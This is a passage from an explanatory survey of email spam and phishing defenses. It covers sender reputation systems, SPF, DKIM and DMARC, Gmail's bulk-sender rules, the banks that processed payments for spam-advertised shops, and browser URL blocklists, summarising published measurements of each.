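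The separation was much weaker on real mail logs. SpamTracker gave a score above 5 to only 65 of 620 emails that a hosting company had accepted from senders that Spamhaus listed in the following month. A threshold of 10 would have flagged about 5% of the mail the company accepted and only 10% of the mail it rejected. The company estimated that 15% of the mail it accepted was spam, so the number of false positives among the flagged messages is unknown. Many senders also wrote to just one of the company's domains within six hours, which left no pattern to compare. The method needs records from many receivers, and a spammer who knows how it works can change the target lists.

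The group's next system, SNARE, needed less information. In *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (2009), Hao, Syed and colleagues combined thirteen features. A server can work out several of them from the first packet a sender transmits, including the sender's network, the time of day, the number of other mail senders at neighboring addresses, and the distance the message travels. About 90% of clearly legitimate messages traveled 2,500 miles or less, while spam tended to come from farther away.

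SNARE caught about 70% of spammers with a false positive rate of 0.2% to 0.3%. That rate was about a tenth of SpamTracker's at a similar detection rate and roughly the same as that of hand-maintained lists. The researchers labeled senders using reputation scores from the security company McAfee, so the test measured agreement with an existing commercial system. SNARE missed too much spam to work alone, so they suggested using it as a first pass ahead of other filters.

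### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

An IP address identifies one machine, and a botnet has many. Providers would rather keep a record for the organization responsible for a message. The domain in the From address is the obvious way to identify that organization, but the original email system let anyone write any address there. Sender authentication, a set of checks that tie an email to the domain it claims to come from, makes that forgery detectable.

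With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of courier.example publishes a list in DNS of the servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiving server checks whether the connecting machine is on the list for the domain in the return address, which is where undeliverable mail goes. Most readers never see the return address, so a scammer can put their own domain there, pass SPF, and still show courier.example in the From line.

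With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the body and some of the headers with a private key, and the signature names a domain. The receiver verifies the signature with the matching public key from that domain's DNS records. A valid signature shows that the domain's key holder signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. Here too, a scammer can sign with their own domain.

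DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the address the reader sees. The domain in the From line must match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner also publishes a policy on whether receivers should ignore a failure, put the message in the spam folder, or reject it.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real courier, From courier.example | passes | passes | passes |
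| Scammer forges courier.example everywhere | fails | fails | fails |
| Scammer uses own domain for SPF and DKIM, but From courier.example | passes | passes | fails |
| Scammer uses own domain parcel-fee.example throughout | passes | passes | passes |

The protection depends on domain owners publishing these records. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) scanned 12 million domains and found an SPF record on 56.5% of them. Some owners also use SPF to protect domains without mail service. Among domains with an SPF record but no incoming mail server, 53.1% had a record that allowed nobody to send.

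The last row of the table shows the main limitation of authentication. It identifies the domain responsible for a message, but a scammer may own that domain. Authentication still lets a provider judge a domain by its past behavior. Pitsillidis and colleagues describe how a provider can count the spam and legitimate mail each authenticated domain sends, and filter accordingly. A scammer's forgeries would otherwise count against the real courier, but with authentication parcel-fee.example builds up its own bad record, and the scammer has to abandon the name.

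### The price of a new name

Abandoning a name is a punishment only if replacing it takes money or effort. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed what happens when it takes neither. One of their examples is a woman who told an online eating-disorder group an invented story. After the group discovered the lie, she joined other support groups and told new stories. Members of such groups have good reason to distrust newcomers, even though most newcomers are honest.

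Their model is a game with many rounds. In each round, players meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. Everyone can see the history attached to each name, and after each round some players leave and newcomers take their places.

Players with permanent names can keep cooperation going by cheating only those who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, however, a player can cheat and return under a new name as an apparent newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating with everyone as soon as anyone cheats, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for the whole group.

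In Friedman and Resnick's answer, newcomers pay dues by cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. Suppose 10% of players leave after each round and established players cheat newcomers in a share q of their meetings. A player who cheats gains 1 now and has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round, as a newcomer. In that round, the player has a 90% chance of meeting an established player and losing 2q on average. The other 10% of the time, the player meets another newcomer and loses the chance to cheat them, which is worth q. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2q + 0.1 × q) = 1.71q. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when this reaches 1, so established players must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time.

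In a large group where mistakes are rare, distrust of newcomers lowers average earnings by about 5% compared with full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing their own) does noticeably better. As long as names are free, better rules of conduct therefore cannot remove this distrust.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" considers two ways to discourage people from starting over under a new name. The first is an entry fee, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poorer honest people. The second is a trusted intermediary that gives each person only one pseudonym per community, with encryption that prevents it from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Identity checks for advertisers follow a similar principle without the anonymity. Email has no such limit, because one person can register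 any number of domains.

Mail providers put new senders at a disadvantage in several ways. Some servers use greylisting, temporarily refusing mail from an unfamiliar sender on the assumption that a legitimate server will try again. In its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google tells senders to increase their volume gradually, and it sets a faster enforcement timetable for domains that were not already sending more than 5,000 messages a day at the start of 2024. These delays affect honest companies with new domains as well as spammers. In the model, some of what newcomers lose goes to established players. Friedman and Resnick found slow starts like these less efficient because a delay benefits no other sender.

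### The bulk-sender rules

In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail addresses. The number of unauthenticated messages users received fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (2023). The same announcement set out stricter rules for bulk senders from February 2024, and Yahoo introduced similar ones.

Google's rules apply to any domain that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Messages from subdomains count toward the total, and a domain that reaches it once remains a bulk sender permanently. Bulk senders must:

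- pass both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and match the From domain to at least one of the two checks;
- keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%, and preferably below 0.1%;
- offer one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail and honor requests within 48 hours.

The DMARC policy can be the weakest one, which asks receivers to take no action. Yahoo is less specific about volume. According to the email delivery company Mailgun, Marcel Becker of Yahoo said that any organization that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender. In Mailgun's survey of senders, 36.9% did not know about the new requirements.

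Google enforced the rules in stages. It began with temporary errors on a small share of the offending mail and started gradual rejections in April 2024, as HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* reported. From June 2024, senders with a spam rate above 0.3% could not get Google's help with delivery problems until they had stayed below that rate for seven days. In November 2025, Google increased temporary and permanent rejections, the latest step listed in its FAQ. According to the FAQ, Google will probably later require the From domain to match both SPF and DKIM.

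The rules had a large effect on authentication. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion fewer messages in 2024, according to Google figures from October 2024 quoted in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If both numbers cover the same period, about 143 billion such messages still arrived. Google also found 50% more bulk senders following good security practice. Valimail, which sells authentication services, saw 2.5 million domains adopt authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

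These figures measure compliance, and the count of unauthenticated mail also falls when spammers set up SPF and DKIM. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, comes closest to a measure of harm, reporting that Gmail users saw 35% fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. Wen, a product director at Google, credited the security features Gmail had introduced over the year. These included a language model that blocked 20% more spam than before, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the bulk-sender rules.

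### What still gets through

A scammer can register a domain, set up authentication, send until the domain's reputation collapses, and then register another. How profitable this is depends on the type of attack. If a domain costs $10 and the spammer sends just under 5,000 messages a day from each to avoid the bulk rules, sending a million messages in a day takes about 200 domains, or $2,000. At the 15 replies per million that Graham estimated for spam, each reply costs $133 if the domains last one day and about $13 if they last ten. Few spam products earn that much per reply. But a phisher who needs to reach only 200 people needs only one domain. If 54% of them click, as in Heiding's test of model-written phishing, each click costs about nine cents.

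Google's bulk-sender rules don't cover small phishing campaigns, which send too few messages. The rules also don't apply to mail sent to Google Workspace, the version of Gmail for organizations, where criminals who pose as executives or suppliers are likely to find their targets. Reputation systems are also slow to catch small campaigns, because a domain that has sent 200 messages has hardly any record to judge.

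A hijacked account avoids the distrust that new senders face. Its mail comes from the right servers, passes all three checks and carries the reputation its owner has built over years. The recipient may even know the owner. When Google announced new login protections for Workspace, it said credential theft was intensifying, according to iTnews' *New account hijacking defences for Google Workspace and Chrome*. A provider can still notice when an account suddenly starts writing to hundreds of strangers, much as SpamTracker looked for unusual sets of recipients. If the thief only replies to existing conversations, there is little in the sending pattern to notice.

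Scammers can also send through a reputable service. A scammer can open an account with an invoicing company, enter a false charge, and have the company email the invoice. The message passes authentication because the company's servers send and sign it, and a provider that blocked the domain would also block every genuine invoice. Wen lists fake invoices among the most common scams of late 2024, often with a phone number that victims can call to dispute the charge. That number may be the only part of the message that belongs to the scammer. The mail provider can check the text for known scam numbers, but only the invoicing company can close the scammer's account.

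## The banks behind spam-advertised shops

When spam gets past filters and sender checks and somebody wants to buy, the seller still needs a website, a supplier and a bank that will accept a card payment. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced all of these for three kinds of goods common in spam: pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. The researchers wanted to know which part a seller would find hardest to replace.

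In one example, the Grum botnet sent an email titled "VIAGRA Official Site" on October 27, 2010. It linked to a domain registered nine days earlier through a Russian domain registrar. A server in China translated the domain into an IP address, a machine in Brazil delivered the shop's pages, and the payment page came from Turkey. The money went to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later, the order arrived from Chennai, India.

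The shop in the example, Pharmacy Express, belonged to a Russian affiliate program called Mailien, not to the spammer. Most spammers by then worked as affiliates, independent advertisers who typically earned a commission of 30% to 50% on each sale. The program supplied the shop's design, arranged the card payments and had suppliers ship the goods. A program usually sent all its card payments to the same bank, whichever affiliate had brought in the customer.

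### From a billion links to 45 programs

The researchers collected 969 million links from spam sent between August and October 2010, some from outside partners, including anti-spam companies, and some from bots they had captured. The links pointed to 17.8 million domains, but 13.6 million of those came from the Rustock botnet and were mostly meaningless domains that its operators had mixed in to fill blocklists with useless entries.

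Automated browsers visited nearly 15 million of the links within 30 minutes of their appearing in the feeds and reached working pages for over 6 million. The team grouped these pages using an approximate fingerprint based on every four-byte piece of a page's code. A page joined a group if it shared about three quarters of its pieces with the group's fingerprint. The team then used keywords such as "Viagra" and "Rolex" to find the relevant shops, and hand-written patterns to match the shops to programs. Almost all EvaPharmacy shops, for example, had the same unusual hosting setup.

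This reduced 69,002 domains to 45 programs and brands, and test orders showed even fewer separate businesses. Most of the replica brands, including Ultimate Replica, Diamond Replicas and Prestige Replicas, used the same email templates and order-number format. So did herbal brands such as MaxGentleman, Viagrow and Dr. Maxman. All belonged to one invitation-only program, ZedCash, which also ran a pharmacy.

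### Thirteen banks

The team tried to place 120 orders, each with its own prepaid Visa card. The card issuer authorized 76, meaning it set the money aside, and 56 settled, meaning the money moved. Almost half of the failures were at ZedCash, which had probably become suspicious of so many orders. All but seven of the settled orders arrived.

Each transaction record included the number that identifies the shop's bank. The 76 authorized orders went through only 13 banks. There were far more registrars and hosts. More than 80 registrars each served a single program, and more than 450 networks each hosted web servers for just one. The Russian registrar NauNet sold almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but a program that lost its domains there could buy new ones elsewhere.

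The finding that three banks handled over 95% of the goods combines these orders with the spam feeds. The researchers did not buy from every domain. They assumed that all of a program's shops used the bank they had seen in its test orders, which turned out to be true with two exceptions. They then weighted each program by its share of the spam, leaving out the feeds from their own bots because each botnet advertised only a few programs. Adding up the published shares gives roughly this:

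| Bank | Main programs | Share of the spam |
|---|---|---|
| Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan | RX–Promotion (25%), Mailien (23%), GlavMed (10%) | just over 60% |
| St. Kitts-Nevis-Anguilla National Bank | ZedCash's herbal and replica brands | about 18% |
| DnB Nord, Latvia | EvaPharmacy (9%), Online Pharmacy (5%) | about 15% |

These are shares of advertising, and a heavily advertised program did not necessarily sell more. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned readers not to expect that closing three banks would end spam, since much of it did not sell goods directly and spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

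### Replacing a domain, a host and a bank

Levchenko and colleagues judged an intervention by the replacement cost plus the sales the seller loses in the meantime. By that measure, merchant accounts, the bank accounts through which shops accept card payments, stood out:

| Part | Cost of a replacement | Time | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | under $1 in bulk | minutes | about 900 accredited registrars |
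| Host | from $30 a month at a host that resists complaints, or $5 to $200 per thousand hijacked computers | on demand | thousands of companies, millions of hijacked computers |
| Merchant account | setup fees, and often money that the old bank keeps | five days to several weeks | few banks willing to take the risk |

The money the old bank keeps can be the largest of these costs. Customers can dispute a card payment months later, and if the shop has disappeared, its bank has to cover the refund. Banks therefore hold back part of a risky shop's revenue, commonly 10% for 90 to 180 days, according to the group's follow-up study, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012). A shop that loses its account over illegal sales can lose all of it, in many cases more than $1 million.

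A program's profit depends heavily on how long its bank account lasts. In a talk about this research, Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, put the business's profit at 16.3% of revenue and its indirect costs at 12.8%. As an invented example, suppose a program with these margins sells $1 million of goods a month. It makes $163,000 each month, but its bank holds back $100,000 of that. If the bank closes the account and keeps the money, the program is left with $63,000 for each month the account was open. Finding a new bank takes three weeks, during which the program sells nothing but still pays about $90,000 in indirect costs. The program loses money unless its accounts last at least about six weeks. If an account lasts six months, the program still makes almost $290,000.

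Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering from the shops for four months after the study. Many programs still used the same bank, and most of those that had switched moved to another of the original 13. The only new bank was Bank Standard in Azerbaijan, where three large programs moved at about the same time.

Because programs took so long to switch banks, the researchers proposed a blocklist of banks. American card issuers would refuse to pay the listed banks for certain kinds of online purchases, as they had already done with some online gambling. A few test orders could identify a program's new bank before the program could open another account, whereas sellers can replace domains faster than defenders can block them.

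### Complaints to the card networks

Brand owners and card networks targeted individual merchant accounts. A company that suspects a shop of selling counterfeits of its product places a test order and identifies the shop's bank from the transaction record. It then complains to Visa or Mastercard, which passes the complaint to the bank. The bank has a strong reason to close the shop's account, because under its contract with the card network it faces fines and can eventually lose the right to open merchant accounts. In June 2011 Visa increased these penalties and classified online pharmacies as high-risk. It also required banks that signed up new high-risk online shops to have $100 million in equity capital.

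McCoy and colleagues tracked the effects over about two years through 429 successful orders from 40 programs. The orders went through 30 banks. The researchers also obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints.

Complaints had their greatest effect on counterfeit software. In November 2011, according to Savage, Microsoft filed complaints against the accounts of every major program and quickly complained again whenever a program found a new bank. That month, the program OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that the program was closing while it looked for another. "All OEM affiliate programs have closed," a forum member wrote, using the trade's name for counterfeit software. Savage reported in 2013 that 90% of the programs had folded and that the remaining affiliates would not sell Microsoft products. Some of the disruption came from an unrelated banking crisis at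 about the same time, which involved Latvijas Krajbanka, one of only four banks that had processed the software orders until then.

Pharmacy programs lost accounts too, but the complaints against them were less comprehensive and brand owners followed up less often. PharmCash lost its accounts at the State Bank of Mauritius and TBC Bank in Georgia within two months of complaints in November 2011. It opened a new account at each bank, lost those after more complaints, and moved to two Chinese banks. Among bigger programs, GlavMed stopped taking orders in June 2012 because of payment problems, and Cashadmin closed, telling affiliates that it was losing more on processing orders than the orders earned.

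McCoy and colleagues also checked what happened to the next order after a merchant account went out of use, with and without a complaint:

| Next order | 185 accounts without a complaint | 48 accounts with a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Programs that received complaints were much more likely to have to change banks, which brings the largest costs, but hardly more likely to stop taking payments altogether. The exception is counterfeit software, where orders stopped succeeding after 6 of 16 accounts with a complaint went out of use, compared with 8 of 44 without one. The numbers are small, and the brand owners chose their targets, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The table also includes only accounts that went out of use. In all but a handful of cases,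 an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

### Screening buyers, changing codes and leaving cards

Since each complaint started with a test order, programs tried to identify who was placing these orders. Fourteen pharmacy programs phoned customers to confirm orders. Others asked for a scan of a driver's license or credit card, and one asked for a prescription. Some programs kept their own blocklists, refusing IP addresses from failed orders or cards from particular issuers, so the researchers had to get cards from several issuers to keep buying. These checks also drove away real customers. After RxPayouts began requiring photo ID from new customers, one affiliate wrote that only about 10% of orders went through.

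Two software programs kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that had complained. They still sold counterfeits of other brands, whose owners did not complain. Several pharmacies began replacing brand-name drugs with generic equivalents so that no trademark owner would have grounds to complain.

Other programs hid what they were selling. Every card payment carries a code for the type of shop, and when the study began in 2010, almost 90% of the pharmacy payments were coded correctly. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes, the share with a wrong code, such as that of a grocery store, rose to almost 50% over eight months and close to 70% in the last two months. One program that sold software ran its payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Miscoding also made the programs more vulnerable, because a bank could close an account as soon as it noticed the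 wrong code, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

Programs that lost card payments altogether tried Western Union, bank debits, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues' sources agreed that PayPal and Bitcoin had not worked for the software sellers. Most customers wanted to pay by card, and over 95% of one large online pharmacy's revenue had come through card networks. Outside retail, *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) studied services that knock websites offline for a fee, and found that action against their payment accounts could also limit what the operators did and make it riskier for them to accept money.

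### Fake shops and their merchant accounts

The programs of 2010 generally delivered what people had ordered. Many fraudulent shops now deliver nothing, but they still have to collect the money. *ScamMagnifier* (Bitaab, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.16 million shopping domains between May 2023 and June 2024, and a classifier flagged 46,746 as fraudulent. An automated browser then put goods in each shop's cart, went to the checkout and stopped before paying. There it could often read the merchant ID, the number that a payment company assigns to a shop's account.

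One large payment company, whose name the researchers withheld, accounted for most of these IDs. The company's records linked them to 14,394 fraudulent domains. Ten merchant IDs accounted for 54.55% of those domains, and a single ID accounted for 974.

Bitaab and colleagues then built a blocklist of merchant IDs into a browser extension. Users checked 497 sites with it, and experts judged 86 of them to be fraudulent. The classifier alone caught 51 of the 86, and adding the blocklist raised that to 66 with no additional false positives. The method has two limitations. At least 263 shops sent buyers through another domain just before payment, so the payment company saw only a shop that looked innocent. Many shops also process cards on their own servers, where the researchers could not see a merchant ID. Such shops made up 46% of a sample of 500 sites where extracting the ID had failed.

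Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* (2025) reports that merchant accounts are still costly to acquire and explains how scammers protect them. Scammers apply for accounts with a respectable website that victims never see, register shell companies, and rotate accounts among shops so that no shop becomes closely tied to one account. In one case, Recorded Future traced eight scam shops to eleven shell companies. In another, its *Brand impersonation, online ads, and malicious merchants help purchase scam network* (2025) found 71 scam shops that shared twelve merchant accounts.

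Recorded Future, which sells data on scam merchants, recommends that card issuers immediately decline payments to known scam accounts. This resembles the 2011 blocklist, but it targets individual accounts instead of whole banks. Victims are likely to report the scam late, because they approve the payment themselves and may not realize for some time that nothing will arrive, and the scammer can use the account in the meantime.

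AI website builders have made the shops themselves much easier to replace. According to Recorded Future, the security company Proofpoint found that criminals had used one such tool, Lovable, for tens of thousands of malicious web addresses since February 2025. Some fake shops don't need a merchant account because they steal payment details and personal data, which a thief can sell or use to spend the victim's money elsewhere. Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* (2026) describes more than 20,000 domains with identical storefronts built for this purpose.

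### Bank transfers, cryptocurrency and marketplaces

A scammer who persuades the victim to make a bank transfer needs only an ordinary bank account, which often belongs to a money mule, a person who receives and passes on stolen money. Few banks will accept a high-risk shop, but almost any bank will open a personal account, so the scammer has many more banks to choose from. British banks disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body. In a foreword to the report, two fraud-prevention companies say that criminals use deepfakes and invented identities to get past the identity checks for new accounts. Generative models can therefore make these accounts cheaper to replace, which they could not do for the accounts that Visa and Microsoft went after.

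The UK has tried to give banks a stronger reason to stop mules by requiring them and other payment firms, since October 2024, to reimburse eligible victims who were tricked into sending a transfer. The sending and receiving firms share the cost, so a bank that hosts a mule's account now loses money, much as a shop's bank does when a card network fines it. Losses over Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system, then fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, according to an independent evaluation summarized in Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports about 35,000 fewer scams, with the most improvement at the firms that had the worst records.

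Yet total losses from transfers that victims approved rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to Payment Expert (2026). The PSR, the UK's payments regulator, points out that the evaluation dates each scam by its payment, while UK Finance uses the date the bank closes the claim. The evaluation's estimate also covers only Faster Payments, and the rule excludes international transfers, so some fraud may have moved to payments that firms don't have to reimburse. UK Finance also reports record low losses from invoice and impersonation scams, and record highs from purchase, investment and romance scams.

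Cryptocurrency payments don't need a receiving bank. Anyone can create a wallet without approval, and nobody can close it after a complaint. Bitcoin worked poorly for software sellers in 2012, when customers could still buy from someone who took cards. A romance or investment scammer, by contrast, may spend weeks winning a victim's trust and can explain each step of buying and sending the coins. Defenders can then intervene only at the exchanges, where victims buy the coins and scammers sell them.

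Buyers on an online marketplace often pay the marketplace, which then pays the seller. Blocking the whole marketplace would hurt its honest users, just as blocking an invoicing company over fake invoices would, so the marketplace has to identify the scammer and withhold the payout. UK Finance, whose members have to fund the reimbursements, wants a law requiring marketplaces to verify sellers and protect payments.

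## Phishing pages, URL blocklists and passkeys

A phisher needs only a web page that looks like the login page of a company the victim trusts, such as a bank or an email provider. The page sends whatever the victim types to the phisher, who uses the account or sells the login details. The phisher doesn't have to run a shop or find a bank that will take card payments.

Few phishers build these pages themselves. Many buy or copy a phishing kit, a package that contains the imitation page, the code that forwards the stolen data, and often code that hides the page from security companies. A phisher can install the same kit at one address after another, so phishing pages took little work to produce well before language models. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Han and colleagues, who let phishers install kits on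 a decoy server. The researchers recorded 643 kits and more than 470 attackers, and the kits were active for less than ten days.

### How a browser checks an address

The main defense against phishing pages is a blocklist of web addresses (URLs) that the browser checks before opening a page. Google's list, Safe Browsing, protects Chrome, Safari and Firefox, and Microsoft's SmartScreen protects Edge. Google and Microsoft collect suspicious addresses from user reports, spam and their own searches. An automated program called a crawler then opens each page to confirm that it is phishing, because a mistake would block a legitimate site for millions of people.

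In the classic design of Safe Browsing, the browser keeps a local list of the first 32 bits of each blocked address's hash. When the user tries to visit an address, the browser hashes it and compares the first 32 bits with the list. If nothing matches, the page opens immediately. Otherwise, the browser asks Google for the full hashes that begin with those bits and shows a warning only if one matches completely. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit values, so if the list had three million entries, an innocent address would match by chance about once in 1,400 lookups. The browser therefore rarely needs to contact Google about an address, and Google learns little about what people read.

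Matching exact addresses has the same weakness as matching exact hashes of messages, because a new address passes. Blocklist operators also can't always block a whole domain, because phishers often put their pages on hijacked websites that still serve legitimate visitors. Some phishing kits exploit this by creating many folders on one hijacked site, each of which the operators have to list separately.

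### Measurements from 2009 to 2020

In *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Blacklists* (2009), Sheng and colleagues tested URL blocklists by trying 191 phishing pages less than 30 minutes old on eight anti-phishing toolbars. Most toolbars caught less than 20% of the pages at first and between 47% and 83% twelve hours later. But 63% of the campaigns lasted less than two hours. Two toolbars that also analyzed the page itself caught significantly more at the start.

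Eleven years later, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, observed victims as well as pages. They worked with a large financial company that phishers often imitated. Many fake pages load a logo or script from the real company's servers, and some send victims on to the real site afterwards, so the company's logs record the visits. In the year to September 2019, the logs showed traffic to 404,628 phishing addresses. The researchers estimated that the logs covered about 39% of the known phishing hosts imitating the company.

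On average, the first victim arrived 8 hours and 44 minutes before a phishing feed reported the page, and the last arrived 12 hours and 26 minutes after the report. About 63% of the victims had visited by the time of the report. Browser warnings then gradually reduced phishing's effectiveness to 72% of its earlier level after one hour and 44% after two. It took about seven hours to fall below 10%.

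At least 7.4% of the visitors whom the company could identify as its customers later suffered a fraudulent transaction. Suppose a campaign draws 1,000 visitors who follow this pattern, and the phisher takes $100 from each defrauded customer. About 627 people visit in the roughly nine hours before anyone reports the page, and about 47 of them lose money, which earns the phisher roughly $530 an hour. If the next campaign costs $50 for a domain and a mailing, the phisher breaks even in less than six minutes. Blocking the page after one hour instead of nine would therefore reduce the profit but not eliminate it.

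Campaigns varied widely around these averages. The biggest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims, and some stayed online for up to nine months on a single hijacked domain. Fraudulent transactions came five days after the visit on average, so the company could recognize customers in its logs and secure their accounts before the thief used them. The team did this for tens of thousands of accounts. This defense works however the page is worded, as long as the page loads something from the real company or sends victims there.

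Oest, Safaei and colleagues (2020) tested blocklists directly in *PhishTime*. With PayPal's permission, they put up 2,862 harmless imitations of its login page over nine months. They bought the domains six months ahead so that a recent registration wouldn't give the pages away. Just under a quarter of the pages reused domains from an earlier test. The researchers reported most of the pages to several anti-phishing organizations as soon as the pages went live, and checked at least every ten minutes for a week whether browsers warned about them.

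Google's list eventually covered 93% of the plainest pages on desktop computers, after a typical delay of 56 minutes. SmartScreen covered about as many but took nearly three hours. Chrome and Safari on phones blocked only 58%, although most victim traffic in *Sunrise to Sunset* came from phones. In one of the six rounds, Google's coverage fell to 65%. The researchers traced much of the drop to a fault in PayPal's detection system, which had stopped visiting most of the pages reported to it. PayPal fixed the fault after the researchers disclosed it.

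*PhishTime* measured blocklist delays from when the researchers reported a page, which is why its delays are so much shorter than the nine hours in *Sunrise to Sunset*. Together, the two studies suggest that most of the delay in blocking real phishing pages came before anyone reported them to the blocklists.

### More recent figures

These measurements are out of date because the systems have since changed. Chrome used to refresh its local list every 30 to 60 minutes. In March 2024 Google announced that Chrome would check unfamiliar addresses in real time against the list on Google's servers, because the average malicious site by then existed for less than ten minutes.

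Other recent lifetime estimates range from about an hour to several months, mainly because researchers measure different things. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) studied domains that phishers registered between 2023 and early 2024. The 768 domains that the researchers reported to registrars stayed up for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for those they did not report. The extra complaints changed little, probably because registrars already subscribe to the same phishing feeds. The study included only domains that had appeared in a feed and were taken offline within a month, so the figures leave out the time before a domain appeared in a feed and the longest-lived domains.

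*An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) studied scam texts that phone users had forwarded to the reporting number 7726 and found a median domain lifetime of 118 days. Scammers renewed or re-registered these domains and kept using them. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) measured the time until a domain appeared on a blocklist. The median was 42 days for the list of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, and other lists took much longer to add the same domains. A domain can sit unused or belong to an honest owner for most of that time, so these delays are a poor measure of how long victims were exposed.

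*ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test of browser protection. From October 1 to 28, 2026, the team's system monitored a public log of newly issued website certificates, opened 552,809 working sites and found 4,042 scams. The team checked each scam in Chrome, in Edge and with two popular security extensions as soon as the system flagged it, then reported it and kept checking for a week.

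| Protection | At first | Within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Safe Browsing) | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Edge (SmartScreen) | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% |

The four tools together caught 27.5% of the sites at first. Only 934 of the sites tried to steal login details, and at least one tool caught 61.2% of those, compared with 17.4% of the rest, which included fake shops, investment platforms and job offers. Some sites may also have had no victims yet when the team found them, so nobody else had a reason to report them. The low overall rate therefore doesn't show that lists have got worse since 2009. But the main browsers still missed about two thirds of the confirmed scam sites a week after the team reported them.

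### New domains

The cheapest way for a phisher to get past a URL blocklist is to move the page to another address. Nosyk and colleagues counted the phishing domains each registrar sold under each domain ending, such as .com or .top, and looked for features associated with high counts. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more phishing domains. Registrars that let customers buy domains or open accounts through an API had about five times as many. Checking the buyer's email address or phone number before the sale was associated with 70% fewer phishing domains, and restricting who may register was associated with 63% fewer.

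These are correlations, and phishers who face checks at one registrar can switch to another. When China's registry raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements, spammers moved to other domain endings, according to earlier research that *INFERMAL* cites. Registrars' takedown speed made almost no difference to how many phishers they attracted. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that even a short-lived page can pay for itself, which fits the six-minute break-even time in the example above.

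Registrars could also refuse suspicious names. The researchers tried to buy names containing "facebook" or "office365" and reached the checkout at 29 of the 31 registrars. One registrar suggested that facebook-login-page.company would suit a site offering an official Facebook login.

### Pages shown only to victims

A phisher can also keep the same address and hide the phishing content from crawlers, which is called cloaking. The site checks where a request comes from or what kind of device sent it, and shows an error message or a harmless page to any request that seems to come from a security company. Many phishers also use redirection, so that the link in the email has a different address from the phishing page. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, only 4% of the emails that the researchers could trace contained the address of the final page.

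*PhishTime* tested several of these techniques on its imitation pages, with these results on desktop computers:

| Test pages | Google's list | Delay | SmartScreen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 92.9% | 0:57 | 93.2% | 2:48 |
| Visible only to phones | 100% | 0:55 | 100% | 2:39 |
| Behind a link shortener | 86.1% | 2:58 | 88.0% | 12:45 |
| Behind a CAPTCHA (a test that a visitor is human) | 0% | none blocked | 42.6% | 3:06 |
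| Visible only after the mouse moves | 0% | none blocked | 0% | none blocked |

Delays are in hours and minutes. The first row is lower than the second because it includes the round with the PayPal fault. Simple filters hardly affected the desktop lists, but pages that waited for a person to act almost always escaped detection. The researchers had found this technique on only eight of the 4,393 real phishing addresses they examined in 2019. It has become more common since, and security companies have had time to adapt, so the zeros in the table reflect the lists as they were then.

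More detailed reports improved blocklist coverage. When the team reported pages visible only from the United States by submitting just their addresses, Google's list covered 20% of them. It covered 91% of an identical batch reported with a browser tool that attaches a screenshot and the page's source code. However, the median delay with the tool was more than ten hours, long enough for most victims to have visited.

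### Rewritten page code

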